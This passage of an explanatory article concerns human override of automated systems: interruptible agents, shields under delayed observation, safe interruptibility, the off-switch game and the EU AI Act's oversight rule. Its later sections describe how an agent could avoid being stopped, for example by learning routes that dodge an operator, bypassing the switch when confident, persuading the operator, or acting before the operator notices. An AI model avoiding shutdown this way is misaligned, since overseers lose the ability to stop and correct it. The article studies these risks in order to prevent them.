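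The framework also lists what an interrupted agent may do: check the status of its work, cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, write a summary and ask for permission to resume. This list is itself an allowed set, which takes effect when the person intervenes.

Stopping may also require new actions in the outside world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for undoing the effects of the agent's actions when necessary. For an AI travel agent, this could mean cancelling a hotel booking, which takes a tool call. A stop that blocks all tool calls would prevent the cancellation unless a person or another program could make it. If the agent has passed work to other agents, the stop must reach them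 too, so *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for systems that track every delegated process.

### How delay shrinks the set

An override takes effect only after the person has noticed the problem and acted. Shields face a similar delay when sensor readings arrive late. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for a known worst-case delay. If the delay is $\delta$ steps, the shield works from the state $\delta$ steps ago and the $\delta$ actions chosen since then.

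The allowed set therefore depends on the queued actions. Speeding up may be acceptable if the car has just braked three times but not if it has just accelerated three times. To save time, the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards states from which the controller can no longer win, because a longer delay cannot make them winnable. In a test with pedestrians, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

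When the shield has to replace an action, the car could be in any of several states, so the shield picks the action with the best average result over all of them. The result can be measured by *robustness*, the smallest number of steps from the resulting state to an unsafe one, or by *controllability*, the longest delay with which the controller could still avoid unsafe states from there. Robustness led to almost the same number of interventions as controllability and takes less time to compute.

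Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA, using half-second steps. The longer the delay, the earlier the car braked, because a pedestrian could have moved a metre closer in each step. The shields often braked, released the brake and braked again, because the worst case they were designed for didn't happen. They prevented a violation in every test, although rounding in the model occasionally left them with no allowed action.

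The same reasoning applies if a person has to stop the car. In the simulator's model, braking reduces speed by 2 metres per second every second. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the distances are:

| Time until braking starts | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| no delay | 25 m |
| 1.5 s, the longest delay in the tests | 40 m |
| 5 s | 75 m |

If safety depended on a person who needs five seconds to react, the car could drive at this speed only with 75 metres clear ahead, and the person may take longer. The guarantee requires an upper limit on the delay. Engineers can often give one for a sensor or a network, but a person who has been watching an automated system for an hour has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do, and may not react at all. The fire game provides no evidence on whether people react in time, because the fire advances only after the player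 has chosen.

A shield should keep the system safe without help until a person has had time to act. The override is then useful for problems that the specification misses and that develop slowly enough for a person to respond, such as a robot blocking a doorway. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests letting some automated monitors stop agents, because monitors can react faster than people. Such a monitor is a fallback and doesn't replace a person's judgement.

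### Will the system avoid being overridden?

An allowed set identifies the actions that keep the specification satisfiable, but it doesn't determine which of them a policy learns to favor, or why. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two permitted routes, and an operator on one of them often stops it. A policy trained for reward may learn to take the other route because the stops slow the robot down. The shield wouldn't intervene, since both routes are allowed.

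Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed *safe interruptibility* in 2016 to prevent this kind of learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains their definition and extends it to several agents. When an interruption occurs, a separate interruption policy takes over with a probability that rises towards one over time, but slowly enough for the agent to keep learning from uninterrupted experience. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without any further interruptions.

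Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, has this property if the agent explores enough. It scores each move by the best continuation available, so a later stop doesn't lower the move's score. An agent that learned this way would not avoid the operator's route. But the result covers only what the agent learns from interruptions, and doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the switch working.

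Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for such a reason. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good its planned action is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ the probability that the person permits it. Switching off has a value of 0, so the advantage of waiting is

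$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose a good action has a value of 10 and a bad one has a value of -10. The last column gives the highest error rate at which waiting is at least as good as acting immediately.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the person never errs | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
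| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An uncertain robot benefits from waiting because it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if the person ever makes mistakes, it does better by bypassing the switch. The toddler in the car is an example of this, since the car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor.

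The argument fails if the robot treats the person as part of the environment, pressing the button whether or not the action is good. Waiting is then never better than the better of the other two options. Reactive synthesis treats everyone outside the controller as part of the environment, so a permissive strategy has no counterpart to the robot's reason for waiting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs and assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Later work relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with limited reasoning who communicates preferences to the AI, which sometimes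 lowers the person's payoff. They conclude that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But uncertainty is not sufficient. In the first row of the table, the robot does better to act immediately if the person errs half the time.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts alone or asks for oversight. The incentive to ask comes from the rewards that the AI learns, so it doesn't require built-in uncertainty. This doesn't contradict Benavoli and colleagues, whose AI has the person's utility as its only objective. But the incentive now depends on how the designers set the rewards.

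Since designers may get this wrong, the Singapore Consensus recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. A shield can help by forbidding known ways of disabling a stop switch, such as locking its cover, but it can't forbid ways that nobody has listed. An agent could also persuade the operator not to use the switch, or finish before the operator notices, possibly using only allowed actions.

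### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state
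- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

The article doesn't require the system to offer alternative actions, but its stop rule requires designers to work out where the system can halt safely. A shield that prevents the system from stopping until every duty is complete would be hard to reconcile with that rule. If a shield is part of the system, its replacement actions are presumably part of the output, so the article seems to let the person override them. The phrase about proportionality may allow exceptions like the toddler case.

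These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems that fall under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems already in use on those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.
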